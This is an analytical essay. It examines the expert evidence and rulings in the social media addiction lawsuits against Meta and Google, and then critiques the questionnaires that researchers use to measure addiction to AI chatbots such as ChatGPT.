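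Anna Lembke, the best known of the eleven, is a psychiatrist who runs an addiction clinic at Stanford. Kara Bagot and Ramin Mojtabai are also psychiatrists, Dimitri Christakis is a paediatrician who edits *JAMA Pediatrics*, and Jean Twenge and Eva Telzer are psychologists. Most of the experts reviewed the published research. Several also applied the Bradford Hill criteria, nine considerations that epidemiologists use to judge whether an association is causal, such as its strength and whether the supposed cause came first. Kuhl ruled on separate motions against ten of the experts. The eleventh, Stuart Murray, faced only the companies' joint motion.

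### The missing diagnosis

The companies objected that neither DSM-5 nor ICD-11 lists social media addiction, and Lembke admitted this. Kuhl replied that a missing entry does not by itself justify excluding an expert who thinks the condition exists, and that the companies had cited no legal authority for their position. She compared the dispute to *Garner*, where an expert had also disagreed with an official body. The companies could cross-examine the witnesses about the manuals.

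The comparison with *Garner* is imperfect because the social media cases involved a dispute over whether the condition exists. In *Garner*, nobody doubted that non-Hodgkin's lymphoma exists or that the father had it, and the experts disagreed only about its cause.

Still, the lack of a DSM diagnosis is weaker evidence against social media addiction than the companies implied. People had ruined themselves by gambling long before pathological gambling entered the DSM. DSM-5 was published in 2013, and Telzer testified that the research on social media had grown enormously even since 2023. Christakis pointed out that the American Psychiatric Association, which publishes the DSM, has described social media addiction as a condition involving compulsive use and trouble in daily life. That description helps the plaintiffs a little, but an association needs far less evidence to describe a problem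 than to add a diagnosis to its manual.

Kuhl gave a better answer when she discussed Mojtabai. She wrote that the issue was whether he could reliably conclude that social media use causes mental health harms, regardless of whether the DSM lists an addiction to it. Besides addiction, the plaintiffs were claiming for depression, anxiety and eating disorders, all of which the manuals list. In much of their testimony, the experts described addiction as a step between social media use and those injuries. If compulsive use worsens a girl's depression, she has a recognised illness even if psychiatrists don't classify the compulsion as an addiction.

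Bagot defined social media addiction partly by the six components of Griffiths's model. She wrote that practitioners and researchers measured it with validated questionnaires, but that these were not yet "codified". The companies also argued that she could not rely on questionnaires that had not been codified. Kuhl found no authority for such a rule and noted that a court may admit competing methods from the same field.

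Codification was a poor target for the companies, because an official body can endorse a bad scale or overlook a good one. The companies would have done better to ask whether the scales can tell addicts from enthusiasts, a weakness that Satchell and colleagues had exposed with their offline-friend questionnaire. Bagot's criteria were open to this challenge because they count a need for "better equipment" as a sign of tolerance, a reading that critics of behavioural addiction research had already singled out.

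Lembke cited the Social Media Disorder Scale, which has nine items based on the DSM-5 criteria for internet gaming disorder. A larger study, co-written by one of the scale's developers, concluded that it seemed suitable for comparing problematic use among young adolescents in different countries. Lembke went further and called it a valid method of diagnosis, though she did not use it with her own patients. Messick warned against this kind of inference. A scale can rank countries correctly and still misclassify many of the individuals in them.

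### Problematic use and the "4 Cs"

Some experts spoke of "problematic use", and the companies complained that the phrase had no fixed meaning. Drew Cingel, a communication researcher at the University of California, Davis, had testified that even two minutes of social media a day might do harm if their timing interfered with sleep. The companies inferred that he considered two minutes excessive. Kuhl rejected the inference because Cingel's report described problematic use as a pattern that includes lost sleep, a feeling of being unable to stop, and damaged relationships with parents or friends. She also noted that the companies' internal documents use the term "problematic use". Telzer similarly defined heavy use by its interference with daily life and declined to give a number of hours.

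These definitions come close to requiring functional impairment. They are more useful than a count of hours, which would group a teenager who edits videos for a living with one who can't put the phone down. But Bagot testified that social media addiction, overuse, problematic use and compulsive use are equivalent disorders, and when the companies objected, Kuhl thought they were merely arguing over words. The choice of words can change the number of cases found, however. In a survey, many more teenagers will report ever losing sleep over social media than repeatedly trying and failing to stop. An expert who treats the terms as equivalent can cite the first figure as evidence of how common addiction is.

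Lembke summarises the signs of addiction as the "4 Cs": loss of control, compulsion, craving, and continued use despite bad consequences. She also includes tolerance and withdrawal, and says that a person need not show all of these signs. The companies argued that almost any pleasure could meet this definition. They said Lembke had conceded that people could become addicted to pimple-popping videos, *American Idol* outtakes and Victorian novels.

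Kuhl read the transcript and concluded that the companies had misrepresented it. Lembke had said only that an addiction to Victorian novels was "possible", in answer to a question that Kuhl considered speculative. She had said that people get addicted to a platform that keeps serving them videos, and that the subject of the videos soon stops mattering. A lawyer for the companies had also asked her about someone who runs three miles every other day and becomes irritable at work after missing a run. Lembke would not diagnose an addiction, because nothing suggested that the running was out of control or had harmed the runner. She said that irritability could count as a harmful consequence but was not enough on its own, and that she would need to know how severe and pervasive it was.

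Her answer about the runner is sensible, and most clinicians would probably agree with it. It also shows how much she relies on her own judgment. The 4 Cs have no threshold, and Lembke's report counts as consequences even the "opportunity costs" of things a person does not do because of the behaviour. Reading a long novel also keeps a person from doing other things. The 4 Cs are, as Kuhl accepted, a simplified version of the DSM-5 criteria for substance use disorders. But researchers dispute whether criteria written for alcohol and opioids identify an illness when applied to Instagram.

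### Dopamine

Lembke explains addiction through dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain's reward system. In her account, rewarding drugs and activities temporarily increase dopamine, and the brain adapts by producing less of it and responding to it less. A vulnerable person then needs the drug or activity just to stop feeling bad. The companies pointed out that Lembke had no study measuring how much dopamine people release while using social media.

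Kuhl did not require one. Lembke had testified that doctors cannot diagnose any addiction with a brain scan or blood test, so they go by patterns of behaviour. Kuhl held that the companies had not shown why an expert could not reason by analogy from other addictions.

Gary Goldfield, another of the plaintiffs' experts, cited more relevant brain-imaging studies, in which "likes" and positive comments activated reward areas of the brain. By his account, one study found a stronger response to them than to money or tasty food. But these areas respond to anything people enjoy, so their activity cannot distinguish addiction from ordinary enjoyment. Telzer and her colleagues found that young adolescents who habitually checked social media later showed different patterns of brain development from those who did not. However, Telzer told the *New York Times* that her study could not show that social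 media was changing the brain.

The evidence about dopamine is much weaker for social media than it was for nicotine, and a claim of addiction that depended on it would be hard to defend. But Lembke based her diagnosis on behaviour, so a jury could accept it while ignoring the neuroscience.

### Separating design from content

Section 230 of the federal Communications Decency Act generally protects online platforms from liability for what their users post. The plaintiffs therefore had to seek damages for harm caused by features such as infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and "likes", rather than by the videos themselves. The companies argued that no expert could separate the effect of these features from the effect of the posts. Bagot could not name a study in which two groups saw the same posts with different features, and Lembke thought it "unlikely" that anyone would become addicted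 to a platform with no content.

Kuhl answered that the companies were applying the wrong legal test. They wanted to escape liability whenever the harm would not have happened without other people's posts. Hardly any claim about design could pass that test, since a feed without posts would not harm anyone. Under the test Kuhl applied, a company can be liable if its negligent design was a substantial factor in the harm, even if the posts contributed too. She compared the case to an employment case in which a woman became severely depressed after an unlawful dismissal but may also have been going through a divorce. Jurors have to decide how much of her depression the employer caused.

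She also gave a scientific answer, which is weaker. Most of the studies had found harm regardless of what the participants were viewing, and Kuhl took this as a sign that the harm came from features common to all the platforms. But a study that does not record what teenagers watched cannot show that it made no difference. If every platform carries a fair amount of upsetting material, heavy users would see more of it and feel worse even if endless scrolling were harmless. To separate the effects of features from those of content, researchers would have to change a feature and keep the posts the same. Bagot could not name an experiment that did this. The companies are in the best position to run one, because they can switch off autoplay for some users and leave it on for others.

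### The excluded expert and the acetaminophen case

Kuhl excluded testimony from Lotte Rubaek, a Danish psychologist who treats young people who self-harm. Rubaek had served on an expert panel on suicide and self-injury for Meta, and was prepared to say that the design of social media could be a cause of the worldwide rise in self-harm. She had not reviewed the research systematically, and the plaintiffs could not identify any method she had used to link features such as notifications to self-harm. Kuhl accepted that Rubaek could diagnose her own patients and say what had contributed to their injuries, but not that this qualified her to say how a feature affects young people in general.

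Kuhl also barred Goldfield and Bagot from telling jurors what the companies knew or intended. She allowed Arturo Bejar, a former Meta engineer, to describe how features encourage excessive use, but not to say as an expert that they cause depression or other mental health conditions.

The companies' best precedent was a 2023 federal decision in New York about the painkiller acetaminophen (paracetamol). The plaintiffs alleged that children had developed autism or ADHD because their mothers took the drug during pregnancy. According to Kuhl, their experts had analysed autism, ADHD and other developmental disorders together, and the federal judge excluded them for many reasons, including that this "transdiagnostic" approach obscured the question of causation. Goldfield and Mojtabai had also grouped a range of mental health problems together when applying the Bradford Hill criteria, and the companies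 argued that their analyses should be excluded too.

Kuhl distinguished the case on its facts. The acetaminophen plaintiffs were suing over two specific diagnoses, few studies connected either one with the drug, and one expert had separated the disorders in other work. The social media plaintiffs alleged a wide range of mental and emotional harm, so similarly broad evidence was relevant to their claims. The decision also came from a federal court and did not bind her.

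Her distinction is reasonable as law, but it has the odd effect of letting plaintiffs who describe their injuries broadly use broad evidence, while those who name a precise diagnosis need evidence about that diagnosis. Twenge defended the grouping by saying that the harms are highly correlated and can be studied together as "psychological well-being". Depression and eating disorders may well occur together, but they can have different causes, and a jury would learn little about one person's eating disorder from a study of average happiness.

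The experts had also grouped the platforms together. Christakis defended this by comparing them to cigarettes, whose health warnings do not need to differ by brand. Kuhl allowed the grouping because the companies had not shown that their platforms differed enough to make it unreliable. The comparison seems least convincing for YouTube, which many people use much like television. Bagot conceded that some uses of YouTube are not social media, and Kuhl took this to mean that a plaintiff would have to trace her harm to YouTube's social features.

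Kuhl decided that the experts had used methods that jurors could reasonably hear about, not that social media addiction exists. She repeatedly told the companies to save their criticisms for cross-examination. Some objections also failed because the companies argued them badly. Their lawyers wrongly attributed a remark in a YouTube video to Telzer, and Kuhl wrote more than once that such errors damaged their credibility. A better-prepared defendant might get further with some of the same objections.

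### Research that supports the companies

The companies' strongest source was a 2024 report on social media and adolescent health by the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, which advise the US government. The report concluded that the research did not support the claim that social media changes adolescents' health "at the population level". Goldfield testified that he had read it and disagreed with its methods and conclusions. Kuhl held that an expert need not agree with every such body or include every contrary opinion in a review.

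The report's conclusion is about effects at the population level, which can hide harm to a smaller group. If social media made one teenager in twenty seriously depressed and the other nineteen slightly happier, the average might hardly change. An expert on general causation only has to show that a product can harm some group of people. The report therefore seriously challenges Twenge's argument that social media is a key contributor to the nationwide rise in adolescent depression, but it does less to weaken a single plaintiff's case.

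The two sides could also interpret the same number differently. In a 2019 paper, Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski found a correlation of −.056 between adolescents' daily hours on social media and their well-being, which means the two measures share about 0.3 per cent of their variation. They considered this too small to matter. Twenge replied that the paper was mainly about screen time in general, including television, and that its result for social media still agreed in direction with many other studies. She is right about the direction, but a correlation that small is consistent with severe harm to a few people or trivial harm to many.

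Such a correlation also cannot show which came first. Christakis cited a federal survey of high school students in which frequent users of social media had a 35 per cent higher risk of persistent sadness. He accepted that sadness might lead to social media use, but thought it more likely that each increased the other. Experiments can help establish the direction. Twenge reported that people randomly assigned to give up or cut back on social media for two weeks or more became less lonely and depressed. But Bagot pointed out that researchers cannot easily hide what they are testing from participants, so some may report feeling better because they expected to. In 2025 Telzer herself co-wrote a paper that called the evidence on adolescents' social media use and well-being "inconclusive".

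For *Overestimates of social media addiction are common but costly* (2025), Ian Anderson and Wendy Wood surveyed American adults who used Instagram. About 18 per cent agreed at least somewhat that they were addicted to it, but only about 2 per cent reported symptoms that put them at risk of addiction. Anderson and Wood argue that frequent use is usually habit. In an experiment, encouraging people to think of their use as an addiction made them feel less in control of it.

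This is good evidence that people use the word "addicted" loosely, and it suggests that warnings about addiction could themselves do some harm. But the companies would find it awkward to rely on, because the 2 per cent figure comes from a symptom questionnaire, and they had told Kuhl that experts should not use such scales. Anderson and Wood also studied adults, while the lawsuits concern people who started using the platforms as children. And if 2 per cent of a platform's hundred million users were at risk, that would still be two million people.

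### The K.G.M. trial

The first plaintiff to reach a jury was a woman known in court as K.G.M. The psychologist Jacqueline Nesi explains in *What we're missing about the social media verdict* that K.G.M. had sued Meta, TikTok, Snap and YouTube. In the Los Angeles Superior Court's *Minute Order* of 5 November 2025, Kuhl refused to dismiss the case before trial. K.G.M. had testified that infinite scroll harmed her, that YouTube's autoplay contributed to her "social media addiction", and that social media contributed to her anxiety and depression. Her mother, who learned of the dangers from the television programme *60 Minutes*, said she would never have given her daughter a phone if she had known earlier. Kuhl found that this evidence, together with Bagot's opinion that such features can cause such harm, was enough to leave causation to the jury.

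K.G.M.'s statement that she was addicted was a self-diagnosis, and Anderson and Wood's results are a reason to distrust such evidence. Her testimony that she became anxious and depressed did not have the same weakness, because it did not depend on her labelling her behaviour correctly.

TikTok and Snap settled before the trial, leaving Meta and Google, which owns YouTube, as defendants. In February 2026 Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, testified that people should distinguish clinical addiction from problematic use. He said that K.G.M.'s 16 hours on Instagram in a single day sounded like problematic use. Researchers draw the same distinction, and many would agree that one very long day does not prove a disorder. But his testimony was hard to reconcile with the companies' complaint, a few months earlier, that "problematic use" was too vague for an expert to discuss. It was also a large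 concession, because a company that accepts that some children use its product in a way that is harmful and hard for them to control has admitted most of what a negligence case needs, except that the company's carelessness caused that use.

On 25 March 2026 the jury found Meta and Google liable. It awarded K.G.M. $3 million in compensation and $3 million in punitive damages, with Meta to pay 70 per cent (Michigan Public, *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial*, 2026). Meta's total was $4.2 million and Google's was $1.8 million (RTÉ, *Meta, Google found liable in social media addiction trial*).

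The jurors did not have to find that K.G.M. was addicted to anything, although the press called it an addiction trial. The word "addiction" does not appear on the Los Angeles Superior Court's *Verdict Form — Meta* (2026) or the matching *Verdict Form — YouTube* (2026). Each form has seven questions, and the jury answered yes to all of them. Two were whether the company was negligent in designing or operating the platform and whether that negligence was a substantial factor in causing harm to K.G.M. The other five concerned warnings. Jurors had to decide whether the company knew or should have known that the platform was likely to be dangerous to minors and that users would not realise it, whether it failed to warn them adequately, whether a reasonable company would have done so, and whether the failure was a substantial factor in the harm.

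A juror who thought social media addiction was a myth could have answered yes to every question if they believed that infinite scroll kept K.G.M. up at night as a child and made her depression worse, and that Meta should have foreseen this and warned her family. A juror who was certain that K.G.M. was addicted but thought other troubles had caused all her suffering would have answered no to the questions about causing harm, unless they counted the addiction itself as a harm.

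The jurors had to separate design from content. AEI's *Why the Feel-Good K.G.M. Social Media Verdict Is Troubling*, a think tank's critical commentary, quotes the instruction that they could not hold a company liable for allowing other people's content on its platform or for recommending it to K.G.M. The forms don't show how they did this. On the form headed *Verdict Form — Compensatory Damages and Claim of Punitive Conduct*, they entered a single sum for K.G.M.'s damages and a percentage for each company, with no line for the effect of the posts. They also found that both companies had acted with malice, oppression or fraud, which K.G.M. had to prove by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than "more likely than not".

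Kuhl had decided that social media platforms are not products, so K.G.M.'s product liability claims never went to the jury, according to SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product*. The jury considered a negligence claim instead. Negligence suited a plaintiff whose condition was disputed, because much of the evidence could be about how the companies had behaved. In the tobacco cases, plaintiffs used addiction to rebut the argument that smokers had chosen to smoke. That argument is weaker against someone who started using social media as a small child, so K.G.M. had less need than the smokers to claim addiction.

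### The appeal and the states' cases

On 9 June 2026, Kuhl refused Meta and Google's request to set the verdict aside or order a new trial. Insurance Journal (2026) reports that she again rejected their argument that Section 230 protected them. MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* quotes her as finding "substantial evidence" that Meta had caused K.G.M.'s harms, "including social media addiction".

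Those words are the closest the K.G.M. case has come to a judicial finding of addiction, but they are easy to overread. A judge reviewing a verdict in this way asks whether the jury had enough evidence to reach it, and views the evidence in the winner's favour. Kuhl did not have to decide whether she believed that evidence herself. K.G.M.'s lawyers read more into the ruling. Social Media Victims Law Center's *Court Upholds Historic $6M Verdict Against Meta and Google* presents it as confirming that Meta failed to warn minors about Instagram's "addictive risks".

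Meta appealed the verdict in July (ABC News, *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame*, 2026). According to *K.G.M. v. Meta Platforms, Inc*, a legal commentary from The Race to the Bottom, the appeal will probably depend on the scope of Section 230 and whether the evidence of causation was sufficient. If the appeal court decided for Meta on Section 230, it could overturn the verdict without addressing addiction. A decision on causation would matter more to the scientific dispute, because the judges would have to say how much a jury may infer from studies that do not separate the effects of features from those of posts.

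State governments were also suing Meta. New Mexico had won $375 million from the company in a jury trial over child safety the day before the K.G.M. verdict, according to TheWrap's *Jury Orders Meta and YouTube to Pay $6 Million* (2026). On 30 March, a judge in the federal litigation in Oakland limited the testimony of defence experts. On 27 July, a Tennessee jury heard opening statements in the state's case alleging that Meta had ignored Instagram's risks to minors, and in August a federal jury in Oakland began hearing claims by a group of states.

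Neither jury reached a verdict. On 26 August, Meta agreed to pay $17 billion to settle the claims of 47 states (Ortutay and Chan, 2026, *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*). The Tennessee trial ended the same day, and CVN's *State of Tennessee v. META Platforms Inc., et al* (2026) lists its outcome as "Settled". Tennessee's share is more than $750 million, according to The Daily Memphian's *Meta reaches $17B settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026).

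The settlement is more than 2,800 times the size of K.G.M.'s award, and it came without a finding that any child was addicted. The states had accused Meta of deliberately designing features that addict children and of hiding this from the public. Virginia's attorney general called the settlement one of the largest in the history of state consumer protection. In a consumer protection case, a state can focus on what a company knew and told the public without having to diagnose anyone.

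The safety measures do not depend on a diagnosis either. Ortutay and Chan report that Meta agreed to a "hard cap" on daily time limits, among other features. Meta can apply the cap without first deciding which users are addicted, but it is a crude response to a problem that the plaintiffs' own experts refused to define by hours. It will interrupt some teenagers whose use does them no harm, and it may never affect a teenager who loses sleep over twenty minutes at midnight.

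## Questionnaires that measure addiction to ChatGPT

Psychologists were publishing questionnaires about addiction to ChatGPT within two years of its release in November 2022. In *Problematic use of generative artificial intelligence chatbots*, Vasiliu (2026) found at least seven such questionnaires, each supported by only a few studies. One is the 11-item Problematic ChatGPT Use Scale, which researchers developed with 1,040 Taiwanese adults. A randomised trial of ChatGPT later used this scale.

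*Development and validation of the conversational AI dependence scale* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces a 20-item questionnaire for Chinese university students. It defines dependence as a persistent, intense need for conversational AI that results from excessive use and significantly impairs a person's thinking, emotions, behaviour and social life. By that definition, students with high scores should be noticeably worse off than other students.

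### Writing the items

Chen and colleagues started from Griffiths's components of addiction and from existing questionnaires about smartphones, social media, short videos and games. They also asked 64 students to rate how dependent they felt on AI from 1 to 9, and interviewed the 31 who scored above the average of 7.88. Doctoral students then helped turn this material into 51 statements under eight headings, including withdrawal, relapse, "virtual intimacy" and "cognitive outsourcing" (leaving one's thinking to the AI). Respondents rate each statement from 1 (completely disagree) to 6 (completely agree).

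All 31 interviewees already considered themselves very dependent, so their interviews could show what students mean by "dependent" but not how a dependent student differs from a contented heavy user. Students often say they depend on something when they mean that it is useful. In the interview study *Effects of Large Language Model–Based Offerings on the Well-Being of Students*, one participant said "we are utterly dependent on this" about friends who draft emails with ChatGPT.

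### Sorting the items into factors

Next, 547 students rated the 51 statements. Chen and colleagues compared the 27 per cent who had the highest totals to the 27 per cent who had the lowest, and found that the groups differed on every statement. This is a weak test, because the totals are made up of the ratings of those same statements.

Chen and colleagues then ran an exploratory factor analysis, which finds groups of items whose answers rise and fall together. If students who feel uneasy when the server crashes also tend to feel uneasy when their time runs out, the analysis will put those two items in one group, called a factor. An item's loading on a factor shows how closely it follows that factor. The researchers deleted items with loadings below .40, items that loaded on more than one factor, and factors with fewer than three items. Twenty items remained in four factors, which accounted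 for 74 per cent of the variation in answers. They named the factors uncontrollability, withdrawal symptoms, mood modification and negative impact.

Researchers choose the names for the groups that the analysis finds, and "uncontrollability" is a doubtful choice. Chen and colleagues say that this factor combines salience and tolerance, the two features that Fournier and colleagues found peripheral to problematic social media use. In a later sample, uncontrollability had the highest average of the four factors (4.26 out of 6) and correlated .44 with how often students used AI, compared with only .20 for withdrawal and .21 for negative impact. The factor seems to measure enthusiasm more than lost control. Relapse, which would be more direct evidence of lost control, did not remain a separate factor.

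Alkan, Boduroğlu and Yıgıter (2026), in *Adaptation and validation of the generative AI dependency scale*, explain that the scale's developers, by contrast, left tolerance out of its 11 items because growing efficiency with AI need not resemble the escalation seen in other addictions. A programmer who gives a chatbot harder tasks every month, for example, may simply have learned what it can do.

### What a good fit means

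An exploratory analysis can pick up chance patterns, so Chen and colleagues tested their four factors on another 687 students with a confirmatory factor analysis. In this method, researchers state in advance which items belong to which factor, work out how strongly the items should correlate if that arrangement is right, and compare this with the correlations in the actual answers. Several statistics summarise how closely the two match. The table shows the results for the Conversational AI Dependence Scale next to the conventional standards listed by Alkan and colleagues.

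| Statistic | What it measures | Usual standard | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chi-square divided by degrees of freedom | The total gap between model and data, relative to the number of ways the model could have failed | Below 5 | 4.39 |
| RMSEA (root mean square error of approximation) | The misfit per degree of freedom, allowing for sample size; 0 is perfect | 0.08 or less | 0.07 |
| SRMR (standardised root mean square residual) | The typical gap between a predicted correlation and the real one | 0.08 or less | 0.06 |
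| CFI (comparative fit index) | How much of the misfit disappears, compared with a model in which no items are related | 0.90 or more | 0.92 |
| TLI (Tucker–Lewis index) | Much the same as the CFI, with a penalty for complicated models | 0.90 or more | 0.91 |

These statistics overlap, so passing all five standards is less impressive than passing five independent tests. For example, the RMSEA is calculated from the ratio in the first row, which would be about 1 if the model were exactly right. Subtracting 1 from the ratio, dividing by the sample size minus 1, and taking the square root gives the RMSEA, which here is the square root of 3.39/686, or 0.07.

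The scale's fit is acceptable. *Development and Validation of Artificial Intelligence Addiction Scale for Researchers* (El-Sayed, Alsenany and colleagues, 2025) reports a better fit for its 22-item questionnaire, with a CFI of 0.962 and an RMSEA of 0.06. But even a perfect fit could not show that a disorder exists. Suppose each of the 687 students had answered one point lower on every item. The correlations between items would be the same, and so would all five statistics, although the students would appear much less dependent. A good fit shows that students who agree with one statement tend to agree with others in its group, but it does not show how badly off anyone is.

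Alkan and colleagues' Turkish test of the Generative AI Dependency Scale had 640 participants, including 48 who said they did not use AI tools at all and so could hardly be dependent on them. The researchers kept these 48 people's answers in the sample and still found a good fit.

High internal consistency is no more informative. Its usual measure, Cronbach's alpha, rises with the number of items as well as the correlations between them. Twenty items with an average correlation of only .30 give an alpha of .90. Chen and colleagues report .96 for their full scale in later samples, after they had deleted the items that did not fit with the rest.

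They also claim good discriminant validity, but they tested only whether their four factors differ from one another. Under the rule they used, the correlation between two factors should be lower than a figure calculated from each factor's loadings. Withdrawal and negative impact correlate at .77, and the figure for negative impact is .75, so this pair narrowly fails. More importantly, the test cannot show whether the scale measures something other than enthusiasm or heavy use. *Is generative artificial intelligence becoming addictive?* (Isbulan, Ergene and Demirhan, 2026) found that daily users scored higher than others on all four dimensions of its own addiction scale. That result would be expected whether the scale measured addiction or fondness for a useful tool.

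### Correlations with depression and loneliness

Finally, researchers compare the scores with measures of other things, such as loneliness and depression. Total scores on the Conversational AI Dependence Scale correlated .35 with loneliness among the 687 students. In another sample of 892, the correlations were .43 with depression, .49 with anxiety and .74 with difficulties in friendships. The scale therefore shares about 12 per cent of its variation with loneliness, 18 per cent with depression and 55 per cent with friendship difficulties.

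The last figure is weaker evidence of impairment than it looks because the two questionnaires partly overlap. The friendship measure covers reduced contact with offline friends, and the dependence scale's negative impact items also cover conflict with real-life relationships. A student who says yes to one will usually say yes to the other.

The weak link between dependence and well-being is harder to explain away. Chen and colleagues asked students how satisfied they were with their health, sleep, relationships and life in general, and the answers correlated only −.05 with dependence. The link grew to −.14, still small, after they adjusted for gender, age, year of study and amount of use. If high scorers had the significant impairments that Chen and colleagues' definition describes, they would probably be clearly less satisfied.

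The separate factors suggest that the total score does so badly because it adds signs of trouble to signs of enjoyment, and the two partly cancel out. Negative impact correlated .54 with depression and −.15 with well-being. Uncontrollability and mood modification correlated much more weakly with depression (.25 and .27) and very slightly positively with well-being.

Students answered all the questions at one time, so none of these surveys can show that AI caused the depression. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this limit but still describe reliance on AI as harming sleep, friendships and mood.

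### Where a "high" score begins

An addiction scale gives each person a score, and someone has to decide which scores are worrying. El-Sayed and colleagues surveyed 718 nursing researchers in Egypt and Saudi Arabia, who rated how often they showed each sign of AI addiction, from 1 (rarely) to 5 (always). The team labelled those at or above the 75th percentile (an average rating of 3.4 or more) "high risk", those below the 25th percentile "low risk", and the rest "moderate".

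This rule puts about a quarter of the sample in the high group, however healthy they are. In a group of 100 researchers who hardly ever have any of the problems, with average ratings between 1.0 and 1.4, the top 25 would be classed as high risk. The rule would also class 25 as high risk and 25 as low risk in a group of 100 who cannot write a paragraph without AI and are failing at their jobs, with ratings between 4 and 5. If a treatment then cured half of each group's symptoms, ranking them again would give the same counts.

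A university could instead apply 3.4 to its own staff as a fixed cutoff, so that the share above it could rise or fall. But the cutoff would still be based only on the fact that about a quarter of a sample of nursing researchers scored that high in 2024. It is also unclear whether such a score was unusual. El-Sayed and colleagues list the average answer to each item for half of their sample, and these give an overall average of about 3.34, just below the high-risk cutoff. That is hard to reconcile with a 25th percentile of 2.2 and a 75th of 3.4, so one of the published figures may be wrong.

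El-Sayed and colleagues say that their scale is for screening and awareness, not diagnosis. They add that a high score may call for self-reflection or attention from the person's organisation. If the score is misleading, self-reflection does little harm, but attention from an employer is more serious. An employer who ranked its researchers this way every year would always find a quarter of them at high risk.

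A sounder way to set a cut-off is to compare scores with clinical interviews. Suppose 400 chatbot users fill in a questionnaire, and clinicians who have not seen the scores interview all of them. The clinicians judge that 20 have lost control of their use and suffered functional impairment. The researchers can then see how well each possible cut-off separates those 20 from the other 380, as in these invented figures.

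| Cut-off | Users above it | Impaired users found, out of 20 | Users wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.4 | 100 | 19 | 81 |
| 4.0 | 40 | 16 | 24 |
| 4.5 | 12 | 9 | 3 |

A student counselling service that only wants to start a conversation might choose a cutoff of 3.4 and accept the false alarms. Someone studying what happens to impaired users might prefer 4.5. The interviews could also reveal that nobody in the sample was impaired, which a percentile cutoff cannot show. They would not settle every dispute, because clinicians would first have to agree on what to look for. If clinicians only read out the questionnaire's list of addiction symptoms, the results of the two methods would match without showing that anyone was ill. Clinical interviews are largely missing from research on chatbots, and Vasiliu describes the current evidence as lacking clinical correlates.

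Published estimates of how common AI addiction is therefore deserve little weight. Vasiliu cites a study of Chinese adolescents in which 17 per cent were dependent on AI at first and 24 per cent a semester later, and another in which 33 per cent of 248 undergraduates in Zimbabwe showed addictive patterns. The studies used different instruments and populations. The Chinese sample also shrank from 5,057 adolescents to 3,843, so some of the apparent increase may be due to differences between those who dropped out and those who stayed.

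### The "AIholic" critique

The main attack on the whole enterprise came from Ciudad-Fernández, von Hammerstein and Billieux (2025), in *People are not becoming “AIholic”*. Billieux, who had warned against inventing addictions but defended gaming disorder, applied the standard he had used in that dispute. The argument runs as follows:

1. At least four scales measure ChatGPT addiction, and all of them follow the criteria for substance use disorders.
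2. To call a behaviour addictive, researchers need convincing evidence of negative consequences, impaired control, psychological distress and functional impairment.
3. Research on ChatGPT and similar chatbots has not provided such evidence.
4. Researchers should therefore not label intensive or habitual chatbot use an addiction. Doing so risks unnecessary treatment and excessive regulation of useful tools.

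The weakest argument against the scales is that their criteria come from substance addiction. The criteria for gambling disorder were also borrowed from substance addiction, and few psychiatrists conclude that gambling disorder is a mistake. In a news report, Bursa's *Study: AI chatbots are not addictive* (2025), Ciudad-Fernández compares the scales to diagnosing an addiction to dancing by the criteria for heroin. The comparison works better against tolerance and preoccupation, which any keen dancer would show, than against some of the other criteria. Someone who keeps trying to give up dancing, fails, and loses a job over it has a serious problem.

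A related paper, *Addictive use of social media scales are not necessarily measuring problematic behavior* (2026), makes a more precise criticism of the leading social media questionnaires. They add their items into one total, which researchers use both to classify users as healthy or pathological and to estimate how many there are of each. The well-being results for the Conversational AI Dependence Scale show how much information such a total can leave out.

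The argument for requiring evidence of impairment is much stronger. This requirement matches the ICD-11 definition of gaming disorder and excludes the student who only drafts emails. But the claim that such evidence is missing reflects the research as of early 2025, and new studies could overturn it. Bursa's headline goes further than the paper, which found too little evidence of addiction but did not show that chatbots cannot be addictive. A company could fairly cite the paper against an expert who relied on one of these scales, but not to show that no user had been harmed.

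### Replies to the critique

El-Sayed and colleagues reply that their scale does not treat frequent use as a problem in itself, because it also measures functional impairment. However, their respondents, nursing researchers who mostly had doctorates and worked at universities, gave the impairment items the highest ratings, averaging about 3.5 out of 5. The typical respondent could be impaired by AI, but it seems more likely that the items describe something milder than a clinician would mean by impairment, since they include shallower analysis and less original research. Those are real problems, but a psychiatrist would not usually diagnose someone because of them.

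A single patient is better evidence on this point. Vasiliu describes a 50-year-old man with a history of depression who had ChatGPT play a woman modelled on an idol he admired. He went on to create five virtual lovers and spent about two hours a day with them, and his sleep and work suffered. He and his psychiatrist agreed to replace the five with two caring sisters and to avoid romance, and he gradually improved over the next ten days. More than half of the students in one of Chen and colleagues' surveys also used AI for over two hours a day, so his hours alone would not have distinguished him from them. The case shows impairment in someone a clinician had met, but it is less clear whether it shows addiction, because he had been depressed before and improved quickly without giving up the chatbot.

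Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026) assembled the largest collection of such accounts in *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction*. They searched 14 Reddit forums for posts and comments about chatbot addiction written between ChatGPT's release and April 2025. Of 794 entries, they kept the 334 in which people described their own addiction. Three coders then noted which of Griffiths's components each entry mentioned, along with some other symptoms.

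Symptoms appeared in 197 of the entries. The most common was salience, in 109, followed by conflict with work, school or relationships, in 63. Relapse appeared in 45 and withdrawal in 38. One person kept deleting the app and downloading it again, and said that doing anything else made their chest hurt. Another spent whole days on stories with the chatbot and neglected schoolwork. Shen and colleagues present these accounts as a direct answer to the claim that evidence of harm is lacking.

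They also sorted 224 of the entries into three types:

- "Escapist roleplay" (125 entries) meant living in invented stories.
- "Pseudosocial companion" (86) meant attachment to a chatbot as a friend or partner.
- "Epistemic rabbit hole" (13) meant asking endless questions.

The strategies that helped people stop seemed to differ by type. Making real social connections helped all four companion users who reported trying it, but none of the three roleplayers. These numbers are tiny, but the difference is plausible because meeting more people won't necessarily replace the imaginary world a roleplayer misses.

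The method is partly circular. Shen and colleagues searched for words such as "addiction" and "hooked", kept people who called themselves addicted, and coded their stories with a list of addiction symptoms, so they were likely to find those symptoms. Anderson and Wood's survey of Instagram users showed that calling oneself addicted is weak evidence of addiction. Shen and colleagues also did not interview the writers or check their stories.

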